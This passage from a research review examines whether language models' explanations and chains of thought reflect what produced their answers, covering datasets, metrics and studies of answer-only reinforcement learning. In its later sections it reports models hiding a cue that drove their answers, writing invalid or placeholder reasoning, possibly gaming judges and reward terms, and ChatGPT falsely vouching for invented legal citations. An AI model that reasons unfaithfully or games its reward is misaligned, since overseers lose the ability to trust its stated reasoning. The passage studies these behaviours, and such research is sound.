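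Adding the concept layer appears to reduce capability moderately. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In tests on smaller models, the reduction did not grow with scale.

The model's concepts are also limited in what they can justify, because Madsen and colleagues attached the labels to passages, and a label records that a topic or style is present somewhere in the passage. Black wings can help identify a bird's species, but a topic is rarely evidence for one factual answer over another. If the model gives the wrong year for a peace treaty, the contributing concepts may be diplomacy and European history, the same ones that would contribute if the year were right.

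## Written explanations given before or after the answer

A sentence can state a reason for one answer over another, which the topic labels in Steerling-8B cannot do. For example, a model that explains itself in ordinary language can write that a treaty must date from after a certain battle because the battle forced the losing side to negotiate. But the model has to write its explanation either before or after its answer, and the order limits what the explanation can do.

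Let x be the question, e the explanation and a the answer. If the explanation comes first, the probability of writing both is

p(e, a | x) = p(e | x) · p(a | x, e).

If the answer comes first, it is

p(e, a | x) = p(a | x) · p(e | x, a).

Both equations hold for any probability distribution, so the models differ in which pair of factors they compute. In an explanation-first model, replacing e with another text can change the answer, but it may not, because the answer can still depend directly on the question x through p(a | x, e). Hiding the question at the second step changes this factor to p(a | e) and removes the direct dependence. An answer-first model produces the answer before the explanation, so editing the explanation cannot change the answer.

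Whether a model explains before or after it answers does not by itself determine how well an invalid explanation predicts a wrong answer. If one model explained first and another answered first, but both had the same joint distribution of explanations and answers, an invalid explanation would predict a wrong answer equally well in both. An experimenter could distinguish the two models only by editing their explanations and checking whether the answers changed.

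### Models trained on human explanations

In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) built models that explain before answering and models that explain afterwards. They started from SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" contradicts the hypothesis that an adult is walking away empty-handed, and the explanation is that someone holding a stick is using their hands. Crowd workers wrote the explanations after seeing the correct label. From a sample of 1,000 explanations, the researchers estimated an error rate of 9.6%.

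Right labels were much easier to produce than right explanations. A network that saw only the hypothesis got 66 of 100 labels right, since words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions. A similar network trained to write explanations from the hypothesis got only about 7 of 100 right. A model that relies on these word cues will give many right answers with invalid explanations.

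In the answer-first model, a classifier picked the label and a text generator then wrote the explanation, starting from the label. Training minimised a weighted sum of the two errors:

L = α · L_label + (1 − α) · L_explanation,

with α = 0.6. In the explanation-first models, one network wrote the explanation and another chose the label from the explanation alone, which closed the direct path. This cost little accuracy because the human explanations were nearly sufficient: the second network recovered the label from them 96.8% of the time.

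| Model | Label accuracy | Explanations judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 84.0% | – |
| Answer first | 84.0% | 34.7% |
| Explanation first | 81.6% | 49.8% |
| Explanation first, with attention to individual words | 81.7% | 64.3% |

These models differ in how they were selected as well as in the order of answer and explanation. Camburu and colleagues selected the answer-first model for its label accuracy and the others for how well they predicted the human explanations.

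The 34.7% figure covers only the 80 pairs out of 100 that the answer-first model labelled correctly. Camburu and colleagues left out the other 20 because, they reasoned, an explanation written to fit a wrong label could not be correct. If so, all 20 wrong answers had invalid explanations, but so did about 52 of the 80 right ones (counting partial credit as fractions of an explanation). Of the roughly 72 answers with invalid explanations, 20 (28%) would then be wrong, compared with 20% of all answers. An invalid explanation is only weak evidence of a wrong answer here because the model so often explained right answers badly.

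In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) built a system, CAGE, that generated an explanation before choosing an answer. They first collected a set of explanations, CoS-E, for the multiple-choice test CommonsenseQA. One question is what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the explanation for "have fun" is that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time. In CAGE, a language model learned to write such explanations from the question and the choices. A separate classifier then read the question, the explanation and each choice to pick the answer.

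On questions with three choices, the generated explanations raised accuracy from 63.8% to 72.6% on development data. On a later version with five choices, the system scored 55.7%, slightly below the 56.7% of a classifier without explanations. A good explanation did not guarantee a right answer, even though it came first. Some of the system's errors followed explanations that contained the right answer. For example, one explanation was that a dresser drawer is the only place to store linens, but the classifier's answer was a different place.

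Rajani and colleagues rewrote the explanations for 50 questions to make them misleading, and accuracy fell from 60% to 30%, well below the 50% baseline. The explanations therefore affected the answers, but they did not decide every one, or accuracy would have fallen closer to zero. The experiment does not show how much mistakes in the model's own explanations reduce accuracy, because people designed these explanations to mislead.

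*WT5?!* (Narang, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) made it very easy to train a model to answer first and then explain. It fine-tuned T5, a general text-to-text model, to write an explanation after its usual answer, without changing the architecture or the loss function. For a film review that complains about the acting, the training target was "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". For each dataset, crowd workers judged whether 100 explanations supported the predicted answers.

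The largest model labelled 92.3% of e-SNLI pairs correctly, and 90% of its explanations passed. On CoS-E it answered 82.7% of questions correctly, but only 30% of its explanations passed. Just 16% of the human explanations in CoS-E passed, and some were nonsense. For a question about what one fills with ink to print, the explanation for "printer" was "health complications".

These averages limit how well a failed explanation could have predicted an error. On CoS-E, 17.3% of answers were wrong and 70% of explanations failed, so even if every wrong answer had a failed explanation, only about 25% of failed explanations would have accompanied wrong answers. On e-SNLI, where 7.7% of answers were wrong and 10% of explanations failed, that share could be anywhere from zero to 77%. The workers judged whether an explanation supported the answer, so a false explanation that argued well for a wrong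 answer could pass. Narang and colleagues warned that the model might make up a reasonable-sounding explanation.

### Predicting the answer from the explanation

Early evaluations mostly compared the wording of a model's explanations with that of human ones. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, pointed out that this can reward explanations that contradict the model's answer. If the right answer is A and the model chooses B, an explanation that argues for A will look more like the human one than one that argues for B. They instead measured whether an explanation helps an observer, usually another language model, to predict the model's answer, right or wrong.

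An explanation can help trivially by restating the answer, so they separated explanations that give the answer away from those that do not. Let S(x, e) be 1 if the observer predicts the model's answer from the question and the explanation together, and 0 otherwise. Define S(x) and S(e) in the same way for the question alone and the explanation alone. The gain from an explanation is

gain = S(x, e) − S(x),

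and the explanation counts as leaking if S(e) = 1. This is a broader use of "leaking" than hiding a code in the text, since an honest explanation often makes the answer obvious. The leakage-adjusted simulatability score, LAS, is

LAS = ½ · (average gain among leaking explanations + average gain among the rest).

One CoS-E question is about when people buy more products, and the chosen answer was "an economic boom". The human explanation was "being able to use", which is one of the other choices. The observer predicted the chosen answer from the question alone but got it wrong after reading the explanation, so the gain was −1.

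The adjustment can change the sign of a result. Suppose 900 of 1,000 explanations leak and raise the observer's accuracy by 8 percentage points, while the other 100 lower it by 10. The plain average is a gain of 6.2 points, but LAS gives both groups equal weight, so it is −1 point.

Hase and colleagues scored four designs, all built on T5.

| What the explanation is written from | Used to choose the answer? | LAS on SNLI | LAS on CommonsenseQA |
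|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | No | −15.8 | −7.1 |
| Question and chosen answer | No | 4.3 | −1.3 |
| Question only | Yes | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| Question and each possible answer in turn | Yes | 6.7 | 10.3 |
| Human explanations | – | 4.3 | 14.7 |

The second row is the ordinary answer-first design. Its explanations had no influence on the answers, yet they scored as well as human explanations on SNLI. The explanations in the third row influenced the answers but scored lower. LAS therefore measures how informative an explanation is about the answer, and a high score does not show that the explanation helped produce the answer. Crowd workers' ratings were no substitute, because the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation revealed the answer.

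Comparing such scores between right and wrong answers is an unsafe way to test whether explanations get worse when the model errs, as Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) showed in *FRAME*. They used the model's answer itself as the explanation. This fully reveals the answer, right or wrong, so the score should be the same in both cases. With a measure similar to that of Hase and colleagues, it differed by 23 to 33 points, because an observer that can already do the task can guess many right answers without the explanation. Training the observer from scratch reduced the difference to between 2 and 6 points. But an explanation that only repeats the answer still gets the top score, and Chan and colleagues concluded that such measures alone cannot establish faithfulness.

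### Whether answers and explanations fail together

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, doubted that writing the explanation first was the better design. They argued that a model can hardly explain an answer it hasn't chosen, so it must implicitly predict one before writing the explanation. They also found that hiding the question from the second network, which picks the answer, can remove information it needs. Given human explanations from the five-choice version of CoS-E, a network picked the right answer 68.6% of the time without the question and 80.8% with it.

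They therefore studied T5 models that give an answer and then an explanation, and devised two tests of whether the two are associated. The noise test added random noise to the model's internal representation of the input words. On the hamburger question, the answer and explanation still made sense with moderate noise. With more noise, the model answered incorrectly and wrote that "a hamburger is a hamburger". On the three-choice version of CoS-E, answer accuracy and explanation quality dropped sharply at about the same noise level.

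In the other test, they masked the input words that most affected the answer and retrained the model. This worsened the explanations more than masking random words did. Masking the words that most affected the explanations likewise reduced answer accuracy more than random masking did.

Wiegreffe and colleagues call these properties necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. Two separate networks could pass both tests if they relied on the same words and failed at similar noise levels. Some of the association also comes from the measure of explanation quality, which is how much an explanation helps another model find the correct answer. An answer-first model that switches to a wrong answer will usually produce an explanation that supports it, so the explanation will score badly for that reason alone.

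### Access to the process behind the answer

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that explanations written after the answer are not explanations. When a user asks a language model to explain an output, the model runs again and predicts text that fits the request. A true explanation would draw on what produced the output, such as the training data, the weights or the internal activations. If the model has no access to these while writing, the text cannot reflect them. Sarkar adds that asking for the answer and explanation in a single prompt may improve the answer but does not ground the explanation in what produced it. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they are supposed to describe.

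The argument's weak point is its premise that a model has no access to the process that produced its answer. Most language models are transformers, which compute each new word partly by attending to internal states at earlier positions. Those include the states from which the model computed its answer, so some traces of the process are available when it writes the explanation.

A model may still not use the available information about its internal states when it explains an answer, and the training described above does little to encourage this. The crowd workers who wrote the explanations in e-SNLI and CoS-E explained why an answer was right, without knowing any model's internal states. A model trained to imitate them learns to write what a person would say. Later researchers have instead tried training models to give explanations that match their own behaviour on altered questions.

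### A shared gap in knowledge

Even if Sarkar is right about access, a bad explanation could still accompany a bad answer, because the same weights produce both and can contain false information that affects both. Suppose a model has learned that spiders are insects. It answers that a spider has six legs, then explains that spiders are insects and insects have six legs. The false statement in the explanation points to the cause of the error, even though the explanation may play no part in the answer and reveal nothing about the computation.

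A small calculation shows how strong this link could be. Assume that a model lacks a necessary fact on 20% of questions.

| | Fact missing (20% of questions) | Fact present (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer wrong | 70% | 5% |
| Explanation invalid | 80% | 10% |

Assume also that within each column the two kinds of failure are independent, so neither output influences the other. Overall, 24% of explanations are invalid, and 11.6% of all cases combine an invalid explanation with a wrong answer. The answer is therefore wrong in 48% of cases with an invalid explanation (11.6/24), compared with 18% of all cases. The explanation and the answer are coupled even though the explanation does not influence the answer. This coupling can persist among questions that look equally hard to an outsider, because it depends on which facts this particular model lacks.

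In an answer-first model, the answer also influences the explanation. Once the model has given a wrong answer, any argument for it will usually contain a false statement or a gap. Sarkar gives the example of New York lawyers who filed a brief with invented case citations. One of them asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that they were and that legal databases contained them. This justification was false and easy to check, and checking it would have exposed the wrong answer whether or not the model had examined its own workings.

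The link between valid explanations and correct answers weakens when the two need different abilities. For example, the shortcut in SNLI lets a model find the right label without the understanding needed to explain it.

### Evidence from inside the model

A shared gap in knowledge and a real connection between the computations behind the answer and the explanation can produce the same text, so outputs alone cannot distinguish them. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, September 2026) proposed a standard for what internal evidence would show a connection. Its experiments introduce a known cause by adding a sentence to each multiple-choice question stating that a domain expert concluded the answer was a particular option, which is always wrong. In three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, this cue raised the rate of choosing the named option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When the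 models then explained their choices, they attributed the answer to the cue in 0.4% to 6.4% of cases.

An explanation may omit the cue because the model doesn't use it when writing the explanation, or because the model uses it without mentioning it. Researchers usually look inside the model for one of three signs of use: a few components account for most of the cue's effect, copying internal states from the answering run into the explaining run changes the explanation, or the cue can be read from the model's internal states. Eftekharizadeh objects that each sign can appear even when the model doesn't use the cue's content. For example, copying in a state from any other run may change the explanation just by disturbing the model.

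Each sign therefore needs a control that uses the same procedure but removes the cue's identity. For copied states, the control comes from a run in which the cue named a different wrong option. The original states changed the explaining run by 0.194 on the study's scale, and the control states changed it by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect did not depend on which option the cue named.

The main test is to find a direction in the model's internal states that encodes the cue, then erase it or swap it for the direction of a different cue. The effect counts as evidence only if it is distinguishable from zero, the control clearly reproduces less than half of it, and the control's own effect is close to zero. In Llama-3.2-3B, the direction encoded the cue almost perfectly. Erasing it had a larger effect than erasing a random direction of similar geometry, which would have looked convincing if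 that were the only comparison. But a direction fitted to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect.

None of the three models met the standard. A smaller fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, met it in the swapping test, but the edits to the cue direction were roughly three and twelve times as large as those to its two controls, which could explain the difference. Changing the cue also changed whether it agreed with the answer the model was explaining, so even a clean pass would not have isolated the effect of the cue's identity. Eftekharizadeh treats a failed test only as "not established", because the explanation might depend on the cue through an untested route. These results therefore do not support Sarkar's claim that such access is impossible, but they are not good evidence that the models have it either.

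### What a flawed later explanation can reveal

An invalid explanation written after the answer can reveal a false belief that also produced the answer. Suppose an explanation says that spiders are insects. A reader could test whether the model holds this belief by asking it about spiders separately. If it repeats the claim in other contexts, it has probably learned something false. If it correctly classifies spiders as arachnids, the mistake may have arisen only in writing the explanation, or because the model had to defend a wrong answer.

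The flaw in the explanation does not show which step of the computation went wrong, or that fixing the explanation would fix the answer. Changing "insects" to "arachnids" in a finished explanation leaves the answer at six, whereas correcting a concept in a bottleneck model can change the answer. The user could give the corrected explanation back to the model and ask again, but the model would then answer after reading an explanation, as it does when the explanation comes first.

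Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, draws a similar distinction for explanations that contradict each other. If a model explains one answer about an image by stating that there is a dog in it, and another by stating that there is not, then either the explanations misdescribe its decisions or the decision process is flawed. Only the second counts directly against the answers. The contradiction alone does not show which is true, but measurements such as Ye and Durrett's (2022) can show how often a flawed explanation accompanies a wrong answer.

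## Chains of thought trained by rewarding only the answer

Most of the language models described so far learned to explain themselves by imitating explanations that people wrote. Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, instead get much of their training from rewards based only on the answer. There is still reason to expect the chain of thought to affect the answer, at least on hard problems.

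### Why hard problems need written steps

A transformer produces each token by passing information through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can draw on every earlier position in the text, but only on what the layers below it have computed there. If each step of a calculation needs the previous step's result, the number of layers limits how many steps the model can do before it writes something. A longer question doesn't raise this limit, because it adds positions but no layers. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only as text, since each new token enters at the bottom layer. The model can therefore do more steps by writing down a result and continuing from it.

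Suppose a model with 40 layers has to work out what a computer program has stored after 500 instructions, each of which uses the result of the one before. The model will generally have to write down intermediate results, and a mistake in one of them will usually carry through to the answer, so the answer becomes tied to the written reasoning even though no one trained for that.

Some long problems don't require written steps. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of three cups and then swaps pairs of cups 200 times. Following the ball one swap at a time takes 200 steps, but a model could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in eight rounds, few enough to fit within 40 layers. A model that has learned such a shortcut can answer directly, and any steps it writes are optional.

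Even on a hard problem, the text only has to carry the information the model needs to reach its answer. This information could be encoded in a way that a reader would miss, or surrounded by false remarks that the model never uses.

### How the reward could favour valid reasoning

In a common form of answer-only reward, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of responses to the same question. A program gives each response a reward R of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm then computes an advantage for each response,

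A = (R − μ) / σ,

where μ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation. Responses with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative one become less likely.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that this reward favours valid reasoning on average, even though it depends only on the answer. Let α be the probability that an answer is right when its reasoning is valid, and β the probability that it is right when its reasoning is invalid. They assume that

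α > β.

If a share p of the responses have valid reasoning, the average reward is μ = pα + (1 − p)β. In a large group, the average advantages are then

valid reasoning: (α − μ)/σ = (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

invalid reasoning: (β − μ)/σ = −p(α − β)/σ.

The average advantage is positive for valid reasoning and negative for invalid reasoning, so training should make valid reasoning more common. With p = 30%, α = 90% and β = 20%, for example, the averages are about +1.0 and −0.4, respectively.

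β is s in the earlier notation for the predictive value of invalidity, so the assumption means that invalid reasoning already predicts a wrong answer to the given question. The theorem shows how training can build on that link, but the link must come from something else, such as the need for written steps. If the direct path fixes the answer, α equals β, both average advantages are zero, and the reward does nothing to make the reasoning valid. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that a base model (one that has not yet had this training) may have learned falsehoods that happen to lead to right answers, which the reward would then reinforce.

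When a model's reasoning is valid more often, invalid reasoning doesn't necessarily become a better warning of a wrong answer. As a simple picture of training, suppose the reward makes every right response in the same example ten times as likely relative to every wrong one.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with valid reasoning | 30% | 58% |
| Right answers | 41% | 87% |
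| Valid reasoning among right answers | 66% | 66% |
| Predictive value of invalidity | 80% | 29% |
| Base error rate | 59% | 13% |

Valid reasoning becomes more common, as the theorem predicts, but only because wrong answers become rarer. Invalid arguments that happen to reach the right answer become more common too. As in the earlier example of an improving model, answers with invalid reasoning are still more likely to be wrong than answers with valid reasoning, but most of them are now right.

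Real training can do better than this picture suggests because a model uses the same weights for every question. A sound method should lead to right answers on many questions, while a mistake that helps on one question will usually hurt on others.

### Valid reasoning on competition problems

Wen and colleagues were responding to a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, which found that reinforcement learning raised a model's score on a single attempt, but that the base model caught up when both were given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues measured this with Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts at a question is right. They suggested that the training only made the model better at finding reasoning it could already produce.

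With many attempts, however, guessing becomes a serious problem. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of hitting the right answer at least once.

Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. If a model makes G attempts and d of them meet both conditions, their measure is

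CoT-Pass@K = 1 − binom(G − d, K) / binom(G, K),

where binom(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. Ordinary Pass@K has the same formula, with d counting all right answers. Another language model judged each chain three times, and the researchers checked some of the judgments by hand.

In one problem, a rhombus has its corners on a hyperbola and its diagonals cross at the origin. The base model assumed the rhombus was a square and then placed the crossing point on the curve, but it still gave the right answer, 480.

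On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, the base model (Qwen2.5-32B) caught up with the trained one on Pass@K but remained clearly behind on CoT-Pass@K, even at 1,024 attempts. The gap was smaller on two easier mathematics tests. There was no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems. A smaller model that had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning also showed no clear gain in mathematics at large K.

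These results are good evidence that answer-only reward can improve reasoning on hard mathematics, though the results depend on the judge. Wen and colleagues mention that the model may instead have learned to write chains in which the judge could find no errors.

They also repeated the training and tracked the share of right answers that came with valid reasoning. This share rose, which the simple picture above does not predict. But after 400 training steps, its median across questions the model almost always got right was still only about 0.7. On a typical question of this kind, roughly 30% of the responses had flawed reasoning and nearly all of those were right, so a flaw was almost useless for predicting a wrong answer. Further training on these questions could not fix this, because when every answer in a group is right, σ is zero and there is no advantage to compute.

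### Causal importance and sufficiency on 40 tasks

A judge's verdict on a chain doesn't show whether the model used it. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues tested whether models used their chains by cutting them short or altering them and checking whether the answers changed. They found that when reasoning improved accuracy more, the answers did not necessarily depend on it more.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, applied a truncation test before and after answer-only training. Let q be the question, t a chain of T tokens and y the model's final answer. After the first k tokens, the experimenters make the model answer and record the probability p_k that it gives to y. Their measure of causal importance is

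CIR = (1/T) · Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T),

where k runs from 1 to T. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the model is as sure of its answer after one word as after the whole chain, CIR is zero.

CIR depends on when the answer becomes likely, as well as on whether the chain mattered. Suppose p_k jumps from 10% to 90% at one token in a 100-token chain. Measured in bits, CIR is about 0.53 if the jump comes at the last token and 0.05 if it comes at the tenth. In the second case, the first ten tokens may have been essential, and the rest could be careful checking. So a low score doesn't always mean that the answer was already likely before the chain began.

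To measure sufficiency, Yu and colleagues delete any explicit statement of the answer from the chain, leaving t′. They give t′ to another language model, the verifier, once with the question and once without it. If ŷ is the verifier's answer, then

SR = 1 if ŷ(q, t′) = ŷ(t′), and 0 otherwise.

A low average means the chains are too vague to follow without the question. Invalid chains can still get a high average, because the verifier is told to follow the reasoning exactly, without using outside knowledge.

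Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, was trained separately on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises that a program can mark. Causal importance fell on 19 of the tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks.

On some geometry problems, the trained model wrote out slopes and line equations and calculated where the lines met. When it had to apply a series of operations to a matrix, its accuracy could improve while its chains shrank to a restatement of the instructions. In the most extreme case, another small model, Llama 3.2-3B, was trained on a number puzzle called futoshiki. By the end of training, its entire chain was "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its prompt.

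To test whether the reasoning helped, Yu and colleagues trained the model again with the same settings but made it answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the reasoning model was on average 5 percentage points less accurate than the model that answered immediately. On tasks where at least one measure had ended higher, the reasoning model was 18 points more accurate. This comparison is stronger evidence than the truncation scores alone that the reasoning model solved many of the tasks by the direct path.

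Causal importance and sufficiency both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. They also rose on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, where accuracy went from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42.

A higher score on these measures doesn't guarantee valid reasoning. One of the MATH examples asks for the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|, which is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5) and an area of 4.5. After training, the model wrote a longer and more detailed chain that described the region as a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), and calculated its area as ½ · 6 · 1.5 = 4.5. The answer is right, although two of those corners lie outside the region.

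### Two remedies

Yu and colleagues suspected that the model couldn't write useful reasoning on some tasks because such reasoning was too unlike its normal output. They chose eight tasks with scores near zero and first trained the model to imitate the reasoning, but not the final answers, in a few solutions by a stronger model, o3-mini. They then trained it with the usual answer-only reward.

| Worked solutions shown first | Final causal importance | Final sufficiency |
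|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% with no worked solutions to between 50% and 63% with the larger numbers of them. This fits Wen and colleagues' theorem, in which the reward can favour valid reasoning only if the model sometimes writes it and it leads to right answers. They too recommend training a model on good reasoning first when its starting point is poor.

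Yu and colleagues' other remedy needs no worked solutions. They added one of the two measures to the reward:

r = r_answer + α · SR, or r = r_answer + β · CIR.

The weights α and β worked best when both were set to 1. Rewarding one measure generally raised the other, and accuracy was about the same as with the answer-only reward.

A model could easily earn these rewards without reasoning better. It could increase SR by copying the question into its chain, so Yu and colleagues scored the chains again after removing any paraphrase of the question, and the gains in SR remained. They did not rule out a similar trick for CIR, which a model could increase by keeping its answer improbable until the last line of the chain states it. The chains trained with these rewards contained more concrete steps and calculations, as judged by another language model, which suggests that the chains did improve.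 But neither reward depends on whether the steps are true.

### Recovering from planted mistakes

Truncation shows whether the model needs more text, but not what happens when the text is wrong. Han, Lee and Do (2026) tested this in *RFEval* with 12 openly available reasoning models. They assembled 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, code and law, and had o3 write a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer to each. They placed this argument at the start of the tested model's reasoning and let the model continue.

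A model passed on a given problem if it met three conditions. First, its reasoning and answer had to agree when the planted argument was absent. Second, they had to agree when it was present, unless the model openly identified what was wrong before giving a different answer. Third, the planted argument had to change the conclusion of either the reasoning or the answer. The models failed in 49.7% of cases, most often by breaking the second condition.

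In two model families, the researchers could compare versions with different training.

| Training | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| Supervised training only | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7% | – |
| Supervised training, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 50.9% |

Adding reinforcement learning after supervised training lowered the pass rate by 14 points in one model family and 10 in the other. Reinforcement learning alone made almost no difference to MiMo-7B's pass rate, so the reward may not be the whole cause. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because Han and colleagues excluded problems on which the model already agreed with the planted argument, and the excluded problems differed between model versions.

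Failing this test can be a sign of competence, because a model fails if it notices a planted arithmetic error, silently uses the correct number and gets the right answer. Under a literal reading of the third condition, even a model that openly rejects the planted argument and returns to its original answer fails, since neither conclusion has changed. Pass rates were lowest for mathematics (28%) and code (24%) and highest for legal questions (70%). This may be because a mathematical error is easier to detect and must be corrected before the calculation can work.

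Silent corrections still matter to a reader who treats a mistake in the reasoning as a sign that the answer may be wrong. They leave a false argument in the text above a right answer, and the reader can't tell that the model stopped relying on it.

### Answers that contradict their own reasoning

In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied a more visible failure in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They call a response faithful if its final answer matches the conclusion of its chain of thought. This is a weaker requirement than this report's definition of faithfulness, because a model can make up an argument that agrees with its answer.

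Researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model to count objects and judge spatial relations, with a reward for the right answer and a small one for using the correct format. During training, accuracy rose, but answers generally matched the reasoning less often. Results varied widely between repeated runs, sometimes more than between different sets of training data. When the researchers added misleading captions and openings to the training examples, the model learned to resist false captions, but its answers continued to match its reasoning less and less often.

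Rewarding the model only when its answer was right and matched the chain restored the agreement between the two. But when combined with the altered examples, this reward led the model to favour the easy strategy of following whichever captions and openings were correct, and it didn't learn to distinguish good hints from bad ones.

Many of these visual questions need little written reasoning. Zhao and colleagues took five models trained with reinforcement learning and filled in a short, empty chain of thought so that they would answer at once. On WhatsUp, a test of the relative positions of objects, SpaceR's accuracy went from 96.75% to 96.66%. On questions that combined several spatial relations, where reasoning might seem more useful, its accuracy rose from 54% to 61%.

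### The effect of a single step

A whole chain of thought can affect the answer even if no single step does. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models and measured how often the answer changed. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, removing a sentence changed the answer 88% of the time for o4-mini but only 5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

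Another model, Kimi-K2.5, answered 96% of these problems correctly with reasoning and 2% without it, so it needed to write something. Yet removing a sentence changed its answer only 1% of the time. Its steps may have overlapped enough for it to recover the missing information from the others, just as the bird classifier could still identify the scarlet tanager by its tail when it got the wings wrong. A single false statement in such a chain would therefore be a poor warning that the answer is wrong.

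Basu and Chakraborty say that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes individual steps matter, which seems to contradict Han and colleagues. Basu and Chakraborty's evidence is weak. They classified Grok-4's reasoning mode as lacking such training because of how it behaved, including how little its steps mattered, so the model isn't independent support for their claim. The classification also conflicts with what its developer, xAI, said when it launched Grok 4 in July 2025, which was that it used large-scale reinforcement learning to refine the model's reasoning. The two DeepSeek-R1 models on their list, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, are probably distilled versions that learned by imitating a larger model's reasoning.

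Several studies suggest that the later steps of a chain matter least. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted one step, for example by changing 15 × 2 = 30 to 15 × 2 = 32, and deleted everything after it. They then measured how far the model's preference for the right answer over its closest rival had fallen:

NLDD = 100 · (LD_clean − LD_corrupt) / |LD_clean|.

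LD measures that preference on a scale comparable across models. A value of 100 means the preference has disappeared, and a negative value means it has grown.

For three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the average on GSM8K ranged from 61 to 97. On logic puzzles, it was 84 for one model, 21 for another, and −52 for Gemma-2-9B, which became more confident in the right answer when its reasoning was corrupted. Gemma-2-9B still solved 99% of the puzzles.

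Ye and colleagues report that corrupting a step has the most effect 70% to 85% of the way through a chain and that later steps contribute little or nothing. This is plausible, since a model often has its result before it finishes writing, but for two of the three models, the effect on the logic puzzles peaked at the last step. The design also makes late steps look less important, because a chain cut off near the end still contains all the correct steps before it. They used only 100 problems per task, and their models had general instruction training, not specifically training with answer-only reward.

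### Difficulty, and what each study measures

Task difficulty explains much of the disagreement. Wen and colleagues found their clearest gains on AIME, and Yu and colleagues found that both of their measures rose on the hardest MATH problems. A model probably has to write out its work on these tasks, so valid reasoning leads to more right answers, and rewarding the answer favours valid reasoning. The reward favours it weakly or not at all on tasks where Yu and colleagues' model did as well without reasoning, and on Zhao and colleagues' simpler visual questions.

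How difficult a puzzle is depends on the model and changes during training. A model that at first needs written steps to solve a puzzle may later solve it within its layers, and its written reasoning can then get worse without lowering the reward. Experiments with mazes, in which a program checks every step, have found that reinforcement learning can make the steps less valid. Designers can hide the question when the model answers, so that it has to use the written steps even for an easy question.

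But mathematics probably did so badly in Han and colleagues' test because of what they measured, since difficulty doesn't explain the result. For example, a chain might contain steps leading to 32, switch to 30 without comment and then correctly answer 30. Wen and colleagues' judge should reject it as invalid. Yu and colleagues' truncation test could give it a high score, because the right answer became likely only near the end. Zhao and colleagues would accept it, since the answer matches the chain's final conclusion. Han and colleagues would fail it if they had planted the argument for 32 themselves, although a reader who distrusted the answer because of that argument would be mistaken.

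None of these scores measures the predictive value of invalidity. Causal importance comes closest, but it can be high when the reasoning is false and the answer is right, as with the triangle that had the area of the square. The predictive value depends on β, and rewarding right answers tends to raise β wherever the model can reach those answers despite its mistakes. Invalid reasoning should therefore be most informative on problems that the model often gets wrong and can solve only by writing out its work.

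## Making the answer pass through the written reasoning

The simplest way to make a model use its written reasoning is to delete the question before it answers. Camburu and colleagues' explanation-first classifiers already worked this way, but they were trained on explanations written by people. Reinforcement learning can instead train a model, by trial and error, to write reasoning that allows it to answer.

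### Markovian training

Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) trained language models under this restriction in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*. "Markovian" refers to Markov processes, in which the next state depends only on the present one.

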